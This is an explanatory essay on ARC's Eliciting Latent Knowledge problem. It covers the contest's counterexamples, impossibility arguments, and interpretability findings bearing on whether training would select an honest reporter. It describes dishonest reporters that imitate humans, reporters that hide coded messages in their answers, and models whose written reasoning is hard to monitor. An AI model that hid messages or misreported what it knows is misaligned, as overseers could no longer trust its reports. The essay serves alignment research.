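Yudkowsky's advice in MIRI's dialogue is more radical. He thinks an AI should never run a search that will hurt us if it finds something, and that designers shouldn't rely on clever defenses to keep the search from finding anything. The SmartVault's planner runs this kind of search whenever its reporter can be wrong. A builder who followed the advice would have to change how the vault chooses actions, as well as how it answers questions.

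## Whether the strict standard makes the problem unsolvable

If the breaker may choose any possible predictor, perhaps every training strategy fails on at least one of them. Good and bad proposals would then both fail the strict standard, and we would learn nothing about a proposal from its failure. Christiano acknowledges this possibility in *My research methodology*, where he writes that his goal "may just be an impossible task" and puts the chance of finding a strategy that looks like it works at 25 to 50 percent.

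### Many reporters fit the same answers

Friedl and colleagues explain the limits of feedback with an example in which developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers never observe whether the sun was shining, so they can't directly reward a correct answer about sunshine. They can reward answers about the measurements, but many models could get all of those right and still give different answers about sunshine.

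In the discussion below the Alignment Research Center's contest rules, one entrant made a similar argument about reporters. The parts of a predictor's internal state are highly correlated, because each layer carries information from the layers before it. A reporter could read the answer from any of several parts, or reconstruct the video and simulate a human, and its loss would be zero either way. Only a prior, meaning a preference among reporters that fit the data equally well, could select one of them. But in the worst case people can't interpret the internal state, so they have no basis for choosing a prior. Whichever prior they choose, the breaker can describe a world where it favors the wrong reporter.

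If the builder can use only behavior, the argument that the strict standard makes the problem unsolvable is close to a proof. People could give the same training answers in two cases, and the candidate reporters could behave the same way during training, even though a different candidate is honest in each case. A strategy that uses only behavior has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't be guaranteed to find the honest reporter in both. Friedl and colleagues' theorem applies to strategies of this kind.

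The builder may also look inside the predictor, which makes the argument much weaker. The breaker would need two cases that match in the predictor's internal state as well, yet have different honest answers. These are hard to construct, because ELK asks only for what the predictor knows. If two predictors are identical inside and face the same situation, it is hard to see how one could know that the diamond is gone while the other doesn't.

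The question might still mean different things in the two cases. One reader imagined two worlds, one where "Is there a diamond in the room?" has its usual meaning and one where people use the same words to ask "Do I believe there is a diamond in the room?" The training answers are the same in both worlds. ARC wanted a different answer in each, and agreed that something in the loss would have to differ. But ARC generally assumes the predictor knows which world it is in, because it can predict how people would answer hypothetical questions about diamonds and sensors. If people couldn't say which meaning they intended, a wrong answer would be ambiguous and wouldn't count as a failure.

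So the information that determines the honest answer is available to a builder who looks inside, but nobody has shown how to use it in general. ARC told another reader that it would basically declare victory if a person could look at two reporters and tell which one was the direct translator. Its counterexample was that the person might not think of a way to tell. This accurately describes what we don't know, but it isn't an argument that no such way exists.

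ARC told entrants that it suspected better data would not be enough, and that it was most interested in penalties that depend on the model's structure. It also assumed that a capable AI could find the correct translation fairly easily if it had the right incentive. In each test case, somebody can describe an honest reporter, and the difficulty is getting training to select it.

### A comparison with human preferences

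Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a similar ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They proved a result about whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do, given that people often act against their own interests.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. *R* scores each action in each situation, and *p* turns *R* into behavior, with the person's biases included. The observer sees the policy π = *p*(*R*), which is what the person does in every situation. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching for longer can't help.

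Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward is the right one. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
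- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always chooses the action with the highest reward.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always chooses the action with the lowest reward.

The proof is short. Let *K* be the length of the shortest program for something. Anyone who has a pair that fits the policy can recover the policy by applying *p* to *R*, which takes only a short extra program. So *K*(*p*, *R*) is at least *K*(π) − *c*, where *c* is a small constant. But a short program can also build each absurd pair from π, so its length is at most *K*(π) + *c*. No pair that fits can be more than 2*c* shorter than the absurd ones. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make *c* very large.)

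Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a planner and reward from their opposites, because reversing both adds almost nothing to the program. The behavior of a person who loves chocolate and usually gets it also fits a person who hates chocolate and reliably acts against that preference.

The second absurd pair resembles the human simulator because it equates what people want with what they do, much as the simulator equates the truth with what people would believe. In both problems, the wrong explanation fits all the data, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

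However, Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behavior. Someone who could examine the person's brain might find that it weighs rewards in a way that none of the absurd pairs describes. In ELK, people's labels on easy questions also rule out a reporter that always swaps "yes" and "no", while nothing in the policy rules out the reversed reward. Finally, the absurd pairs are among the simplest for every policy, whereas a complexity penalty in ELK favors the translator for some predictors and the simulator for others.

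The paper also doesn't show that every prior fails. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, though they give good reasons, such as the amount of detail needed to specify each bias. They see "no reason for despair", because there are many assumptions between simplicity alone, which is too weak, and the assumption that people are rational apart from random mistakes, which is too strong. They also point out that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. People must therefore share some assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, and developers could build similar ones into an AI. A builder in ELK likewise needs an assumption about which features of a predictor count as knowledge. The strict standard allows such an assumption, as long as the builder doesn't use it to dismiss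 a predictor for being unlikely.

### What counts as plausible

The breaker might also make the problem unsolvable by always proposing a stranger world. Christiano calls his problem statement "incredibly imprecise", partly because he has no definition of a plausible failure story. When a commenter asked for one, he replied that he didn't need to draw a firm line. He said the most plausible failure anyone can think of may become less plausible over time, and the aim is to reach a point where it is obviously completely implausible.

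A breaker with this much freedom can attack almost any proposal. Another commenter on *My research methodology* offered a single failure story for all competitive schemes that use helper models. In this story, no model is both capable enough to help with safety and simple enough for people to be sure it is safe, so researchers who follow such a scheme eventually train a dangerous helper with no trustworthy helper to check it. The commenter added that evolution doesn't seem to have produced any creature between the first mammal and humans that meets both conditions.

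This story is weak as a counterexample. It assumes that no safe and useful helper exists, which is what a builder with such a scheme would be trying to disprove. It also doesn't explain how the helper thinks or why it does harm. But Christiano has to judge for himself when a story has enough detail. Rohin Shah told him that this judgment took a fair amount of intuition, and that Shah didn't feel he could make it himself. Two careful breakers could therefore disagree about whether the same proposal had failed.

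Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal values. The breaker first replied that a bad reporter could hide messages in its choice of words. ARC thought that such channels are essentially always available, so it gave only an honorable mention to a proposal that failed in this way.

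Other entrants limited how answers could be worded and required them to be consistent with one another. To defeat these proposals, the breaker had to assume that a reporter could efficiently encode its messages in a complete and believable story about the world, perhaps using details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

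So ARC did change the target, but it said when it did. The scoring was still rough. ARC admits to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to applying slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

### Whether one predictor could have all nine features

A proposal has to work for a predictor with all nine of ARC's difficult features, but the contest rules don't describe such a predictor. ARC advised anyone who proposed a penalty to check it on at least one concrete case with all nine.

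The Game of Life predictor comes close to making the problem unsolvable under the strict standard. It has short rules, an enormous net and a very long translation table, while the human simulator's task is easy. A grid large enough to contain people could presumably also contain cameras, and thieves who fool the cameras without leaving a trace.

The fifth feature is that a model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it has computed what is true, and this is harder to include. The predictor works through the history of the grid in order. To tell early on that a fake will fool people, a reporter would have to recognize a rigged camera among the cells, which takes a lot of computation because of the first and third features. A human simulator avoids this computation by waiting for the video, but then it can't answer early.

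The breaker can probably repair this. Suppose the predictor has a shortcut for cameras that somebody has connected to a recording. It copies the rest of the recording into its forecast immediately and works out what happens to the diamond later. A reporter could then read the fake video early and simulate a person watching it. The predictor is no longer a pure Game of Life simulation, and its description is a little longer, but it is still consistent.

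The first and sixth features may conflict more seriously. The first lets the breaker make the translator as complex as they like, and the sixth gives the predictor a shorter description than the human's net. A participant in one discussion of ELK had some hope that the translator's complexity could be limited. If the predictor's knowledge includes only what it uses to get a low loss, the translator's complexity might not need to exceed the predictor's by more than an amount that depends only on the human's model.

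Let *T*, *P* and *H* be the complexities of the translator, the predictor and the human's model. The suggested bound is *T* ≤ *P* + *g*(*H*) for some function *g*. Since the sixth feature makes *P* smaller than *H*, *T* would be less than *H* + *g*(*H*), which depends only on the human's model. The breaker could not keep increasing *T* while *H* stayed fixed.

Whether this makes a complexity penalty work depends on *g*. Suppose that *P* is 1,000, *H* is 5,000 and a human simulator has a complexity of about *H*. If *g*(*H*) is 3,000, the translator's complexity is at most 4,000 and the penalty favors it. If *g*(*H*) is 50,000, the translator's complexity might be as high as 51,000, and the penalty could easily favor the simulator. A builder would have to prove that the limit exists and that it is low enough. A short translator might also be very slow, for instance if it has to search the predictor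 for each concept, so a penalty on computation time could still favor the simulator.

ARC doesn't always use the same predictor to defeat different proposals. A grid keeps each fact in a predictable place, so a reporter that may read only a small fixed part of the predictor might do well there. ARC defeated that proposal with a predictor that stores its claims in an unpredictable order. This is fair under the strict standard, because a strategy has to work on every predictor. But a builder could respond by inspecting the predictor first and then choosing a method, as in this invented example:

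| Strategy | Grid predictor | List predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Read a small fixed part | Honest | Dishonest |
| Use a method designed for lists | Dishonest | Honest |
| Inspect the predictor, then choose | Honest | Honest |

The breaker has defeated the first two strategies but not the third, which requires a new counterexample, such as a predictor that keeps some facts in a grid and others in a list, or one whose structure is hard to recognize. Separate failures therefore don't show that every combination fails.

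### The contest results

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, after ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. Across all 197 proposals, ARC awarded $274,000 in total for 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, which were worth $1,000 each. The rules offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break, but nobody won that much.

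One of the $20,000 ideas was good but still failed. In its example, a thief takes one second to raise a fake screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way. A human simulator would report the theft nine times, then switch to saying the diamond was safe. The builder could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

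To apply this penalty, the builder needs to tell when the world has changed only a little. The obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. ARC replied with a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so the translator's answers would change sharply too. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem, but it didn't claim that none exists.

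The table gives ARC's replies to four other families of proposals. It had reservations about two of these counterexamples:

| Proposal | Counterexample | ARC's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter uses the state as a random seed to pick a believable story | None |
| Penalize reporters that help another model predict people | The reporter scrambles its model of people so that nothing else can use it | None |
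| Reward answers that help a second AI | The reporter hides messages in its answers | The harder version needs a new pessimistic assumption |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor works out what people would believe and discards the rest | This may take too much computation |

In the last case, ARC expected a real compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and human imitation in others. The proposal fails the strict standard if the breaker's compressor is possible, but it might still make honest reporting much more common.

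The overlap between entries weakens the evidence from the number of failures. ARC was surprised by how much the entries overlapped, and most of them explored approaches it had already considered. A few families covered about 90 percent of the submissions, so the contest tested something much closer to a dozen or so ideas than 197. Entrants also had only weeks to work. The results make it unlikely that ARC had simply overlooked an easy solution to ELK, but they are much weaker evidence about strategies that would take years to develop, and no evidence about strategies that nobody submitted.

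### Strategies that cost too much

Some proposals fail only because ARC wants a competitive solution. One contestant suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can understand. The reply was that the most efficient predictor might think in completely alien concepts, so developers who insisted on familiar ones could end up with a worse model and lose to those who didn't. The proposal might work in practice if the loss of performance was small and developers agreed to accept it, but ARC wanted a solution that didn't depend on those conditions.

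The contestant then raised a harder objection by asking why the same counterexample doesn't defeat every method that makes training choose the translator. If the human simulator is simpler and faster, any such method will add some overhead.

Extra compute for the reporter matters less than restrictions on the predictor. If training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes 10, doubling the reporter's share raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9 percent. Restricting the predictor's concepts could make all of its forecasts worse. The budget therefore rules out some strategies, but not every penalty on dishonest reporters.

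Removing the limit on computation might not solve the problem either. When a reader asked whether ELK was already solved for people with unlimited computation, the reply was a guess that teaching people what the predictor knows still wouldn't work without a lot more effort, although the counterexamples would get weirder. Another reader asked for any solution, even a very inefficient one. Developers could train a model to predict what people would predict, but they would give up whatever it might have learned beyond human understanding. ARC knew of no solution, however inefficient, for a model that keeps this knowledge, and thought finding one would be major progress.

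### What an impossibility result would be worth

ARC's stated goal is a strategy for which it can't think of a counterexample, which is easier to reach than a strategy for which none exists. When a commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out the difference, Christiano replied that it wouldn't matter until somebody found a strategy that nobody could break. At that point, he said, people would try to explain why they couldn't think of a failure. At best he expects convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure, not a literal proof of safety.

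This makes success possible even if some undiscovered predictor would defeat the strategy. It also makes success depend on how good the breakers are and how long they try.

If every strategy keeps failing, Christiano would try to combine the failures into one account of why alignment could be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition", because it might reveal an assumption about the world that any working method needs. He is optimistic partly because he thinks people in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why they can't. He admits that problems in that field are usually stated much more precisely.

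In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving ELK or understanding clearly why it is hard. The contest, which ended in February 2022, left them with many separate counterexamples but no general explanation. Friedl and colleagues' theorem provides one for one kind of strategy. A builder who accepts the theorem can stop looking for a guarantee from better feedback alone and start with the predictor's internal state.

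## What trained networks show about the assumptions

A builder who starts from the predictor's internal state can draw on far more research than in 2021. Researchers have since examined large language models neuron by neuron, and ARC has tried to explain some tiny networks completely. Few of these researchers were trying to test ARC's counterexamples, but their results bear on the breaker's assumptions.

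### Concepts that people lack

The breaker assumes that a predictor may use concepts that people don't have. The game-playing system AlphaZero seems to be a real example. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters learn some of its concepts by solving puzzles about board positions, without having the concepts explained in words. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a book excerpt, the grandmasters got better at the puzzles. Their comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, though it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

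Some of the improvement may have come from practice. But if the grandmasters learned even a few new concepts, training had given the network concepts that the best human players lacked, so this kind of mismatch already exists.

The stronger assumption, that people can't make sense of such concepts, gets less support, since the grandmasters apparently made sense of some. Kim drew on the "zone of proximal development", a teaching term for what a learner can manage with help. Because the method looks for concepts within reach, it can't be used to estimate how many of AlphaZero's concepts are out of reach. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers will probably soon find solutions that physicists can't understand, but he thinks tools, perhaps AI tools, could break these into manageable pieces.

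Chess is also an easier case than the SmartVault, because grandmasters and AlphaZero share the concept of a king and have the same information about which square it stands on, whereas the breaker's predictor may have no concept of a diamond. Kim's method also gives people a concept from the network, while a direct translator has to answer a question in concepts people already have.

Language models look much less alien. Researchers have found neurons in them for Donald Trump, the *Titanic* and the state of Colorado. But these models learned from text that people wrote, so it isn't surprising that they picked up people's concepts, and a predictor that learns from video might not pick them up.

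Image models are a closer comparison. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes training versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for particular kinds. The concepts became more specific as the network grew, but they stayed recognizable. This is only mild evidence against the breaker, because an image-recognition network is trained to sort pictures into categories that people chose, and the SmartVault's predictor is not.

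### How long the dictionary would be

A complexity penalty favors honesty only if the dictionary between the network's concepts and ours is short enough. Until recently, research on neurons, the individual units of a network, suggested that this dictionary would be very long, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

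The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to store than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. A translator would then have to separate the concepts before reading them. Researchers tried to do this with sparse autoencoders, extra models that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and much of the field had misread some of the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) explains that the cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

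In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he now estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The 90 percent figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. For example, the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one topic or several. Cammarata himself treats it as a rough indication.

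Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because researchers can know what most parts of a model respond to without knowing how those parts work together.

In a follow-up study with a clearer design, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They first switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations on each pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what makes each neuron fire and what later parts of the network do with its output.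 Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A judge model that saw only the description could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions. The simulated values repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

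These descriptions are short and look a lot like entries in the translator's dictionary, which is encouraging for a complexity penalty. But random text is an easy comparison, whereas a reporter in the SmartVault has to distinguish a scene with a diamond from a nearly identical scene with a picture of one. The descriptions also leave out more than a quarter of the repairable effect, and a few missing details could matter a great deal if a thief is exploiting them.

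### Concepts and claims

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John".

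Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a translator might not need a new dictionary for each layer. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

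The circuits for simple tasks can be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that accounting for a model's behavior took no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior on one grammar task.

These results mostly concern concepts, whereas a reporter has to translate whole claims. A neuron for "diamond" could fire when the diamond is on the pedestal, when a thief is carrying it, and when a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it. A list of neurons that each match one concept is a useful start, but the reporter also has to account for how the network combines "diamond" with a place and a time, and whether the network represents that combination as real or only as appearing on camera.

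### Larger networks

The breaker also assumes that the translator must do more work as the predictor gets larger. In one version of this assumption, a single human concept depends on a fixed share of the network, however large it gets.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured something related in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the most active neurons on each token, switched off the others, and found how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. The table gives the results for the four families of "dense" models, which have no router. The growth in parameters is calculated from the sizes.

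| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

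The number of neurons rises in every family, as the breaker would expect, but more slowly than the number of parameters. The share of neurons falls, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3. These neurons support everything the model predicts about the next token, so a single concept probably needs far fewer. A fixed share therefore seems to describe these models poorly.

The count per token matters more for a penalty on computation time than for one on complexity. A translator may need to read only the active neurons to answer one question, but its dictionary has to cover every neuron it might need, and the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grows 36-fold.

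inneratom-ai also found that some of the neatness in mixture-of-experts models may come from the router. In two such models, a neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but sorting the same tokens by a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study hadn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire used. It did find that the Goodfire model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 percent, once one counts a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues left untouched.

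For ELK, a more serious problem is that both studies judge neurons by their effect on *average* loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that hidden tampering occurs in one scene in 10,000, and that switching off the weak neurons doubles the predictor's loss on those scenes but doesn't change it elsewhere. If all scenes start with the same loss, the average rises by 0.01 percent, far below the limit of 2.9 percent. The weak neurons could contain the knowledge that the reporter needs, and neither study would detect it. The same test on scenes with known tampering would be much more informative.

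### Readable parts of a network nobody understands

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of much smaller networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

ARC requires an explanation to make it possible to estimate how well a network performs by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on examples. For a *full* understanding, ARC also says the explanation's total "surprise", measured in bits, should be no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. Surprise comes from each check that could easily have come out differently and from any part of the network's performance that the explanation leaves unexplained.

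The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. The first step in explaining it is to check the signs and sizes of the parameters, which takes 14 bits. Comparing pairs of coefficients in four regions takes 4 more. In each of two other regions, a pair of coefficients has to match to within about one part in 2¹¹, which takes 11 bits per region. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, and ARC finds it plausible that training needed about that much optimization. The explanation predicts one error in about 13,000 lists, very close to the measured rate. Getting an equally good estimate by running the network on random lists would take tens of thousands of lists.

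ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It has not managed to explain one with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden neurons, takes lists of ten numbers as input and gives the right answer for 95.3 percent of them. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random testing does.

This seems to support the breaker, since a predictor would have billions of times as many parameters. But ARC did work out what five of the 16 neurons do, and two of them are a good illustration of direct translation. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' old values. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the neurons behave like this:

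| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the trained network, the sum of two neurons, once rescaled, is always approximately the largest positive number so far. A reporter can therefore answer "What is the largest number so far?" just by adding those two neurons. So a very short translation can exist for one question even when nobody can explain the network as a whole.

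It is harder to know how far to trust that translation. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and approximation errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. ARC also built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses the same idea and gets 99 percent of lists right. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, so an explanation can describe a good way to do the task without describing what the trained network does.

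Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's team shifted from this goal to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey finds that fully explaining a network's mechanisms is difficult but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main defense.

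A tool that turns internal activity into text is a reporter, and it could pass people's checks by writing what they find believable. Progress on these tools makes the direct translator look more attainable, but doesn't show whether training would select it.

### Knowledge that the answers leave out

A counterexample requires a model that gives a wrong answer even though it knows the right one. Trained networks can do this. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by training it to do badly on questions that require that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through such training on cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This shows that gradient descent can change what a model answers while leaving much of its knowledge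 in place. But the developers were aiming for bad answers, so it doesn't show that training for honest answers would produce a dishonest reporter.

Models also work out things that they don't write down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, and it revealed reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output. They found a small set of internal representations that the model can report and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing.

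This is encouraging if the reportable representations include the predictor's knowledge of tampering. But if the predictor detects the camera hack automatically, much as a person's visual system recognizes a face, the technique could miss it. The breaker can easily assume the second case, and that assumption is fairly realistic because so much processing is automatic.

Newer models also seem to do more unwritten reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

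### Reporters that copy human mistakes

The evidence that reporters would simulate *humans* is less direct. EleutherAI's project page on ELK points out that human writing contains many falsehoods, which means that a false sentence can be a more probable continuation than a true one. A language model that predicts text well therefore has to predict common mistakes. Learning what people believe, as well as what is true, would help it predict text, and the model could then support either a reporter that simulates humans or one that reports the truth.

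A controlled experiment can test which of the two a reporter uses, provided researchers know the true answers to the questions and use an artificial supervisor that makes known kinds of mistakes. Mistakes in the training labels would favor the simulator, so it is more informative to train the reporter only on easy questions, which the supervisor answers correctly. Researchers then test the reporter on hard questions, which the supervisor would get wrong, and check whether it gives the true answers or the supervisor's.

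Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a method solves all of ELK. The researchers must know the answers to the hard questions, so they can only use concepts that people understand and facts that people can check. An experiment on a predictor with alien concepts would need another way to identify the honest answers.

Shone and Dunlap provide more direct evidence for a different assumption, that a reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people. They compared models before and after finetuning, extra training that gave them hidden or unwanted behavior, and found that it reused functions that neurons already had. Training a reporter from a copy of the predictor would probably work the same way, so the reporter might not have to learn how people think from scratch. The assumption therefore looks like one of the breaker's more realistic ones.

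But the translator can also reuse parts of the predictor if the predictor already has neurons for diamonds and thieves. Reuse leaves both reporters with less to compute, and this experiment doesn't show which one benefits more.

In the same study, Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text without training on human-labeled examples, using neurons they selected by what makes them fire and what they contribute. Such a detector can't learn mistakes from labels, although whoever selects the neurons may misunderstand them. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. A builder might accept the lower accuracy to avoid training a human simulator, or compare the neuron detector with a trained classifier and investigate plans on which they disagree.

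Experts looked at the cat-and-car neuron for years and took it for a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata disagrees, so either he or they misunderstood the neuron. Somebody who looks inside two reporters could just as easily misjudge which one is honest.

### Measurements of today's networks and the next ones

The realistic standard depends on what gradient descent would plausibly produce, so one well-understood network can support a breaker's assumption. AlphaZero supports the assumption that a network can learn concepts experts lack, and the unlearning experiments support the assumption that a network can have knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. A builder can no longer call either assumption unrealistic in principle, though the breaker still has to connect it to a particular failure.

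The builder can't use a negative result in the same way. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that Cammarata could easily interpret. After some ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same number of parameters and the same training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Engineers had introduced these changes to help deep networks learn, and they made the neurons easier to interpret by accident. The next improvement could also make networks harder to interpret by accident.

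Researchers outside the companies can't even check all of today's networks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's methods to carry over to the companies' own models, but notes that nobody outside knows whether they work on the companies' secret architectures. A switch to fully recurrent networks, which repeatedly feed their internal state back into themselves, might also limit which methods carry over.

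A steady trend across many model sizes would still be useful. If the share of neurons a model needs kept falling as models grew, a breaker who assumed a fixed share would have to explain what might reverse the trend. Developers could also repeat the measurement on every new network before relying on that network. But they can test whether a short translation is correct only on questions they have some way to answer, and a more capable predictor will know more things they can't check.

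## Informal standards between possible and likely

Experiments on today's networks can't settle what later training will produce, so anyone dismissing a counterexample as unrealistic needs a rule for how realistic it must be. Researchers have suggested several rules between rejecting a proposal for any possible failure and rejecting it only for a likely one.

To compare them, suppose that the SmartVault's predictor uses only low-level physics. It tracks particles, calculates how they will move, and derives the camera's picture from the result, without any concept of a diamond or a thief. Christiano found that no computer can fully simulate a world that contains it, so suppose also that the predictor simulates only the vault, in as much detail as it can, on a computer outside the vault. Finally, let the mismatch factor *k* be 1,000. With that value, a complexity penalty favors the human simulator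 in the earlier invented example.

Christiano and colleagues consider deep mismatches in physics useful to think about but not very likely. They add in a footnote that if one occurred, people might well understand it faster through science than a network could through gradient descent, because scientists are good at tracking how new structures make up old ones. The physics predictor is therefore a better counterexample to a complexity penalty than to a proposal that teaches people what the predictor knows.

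### Five grades of caution

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how Christiano's approach differs from others and described five grades of caution. The last column of the table applies each grade to the complexity penalty.

| Grade | When a researcher is satisfied | Does the physics predictor defeat the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Somebody can tell a story about how the proposal works | No |
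| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome | No, if such predictors are rare |
| Worst case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure | It depends on what "plausible" means |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure | Yes |
| Security mindset | The same, and somebody has also written an argument for safety from concrete premises that are each very likely true | Yes |

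Kokotajlo expected many AI companies to be naive. He expected the better ones, which have large and respected safety teams, to consider the typical case. He thought Christiano worked to a worst-case standard and MIRI advocated security mindset.

The typical-case standard is lenient. If "the most likely outcome" means one with a probability above 50 percent, a penalty that fails on two out of five networks would pass.

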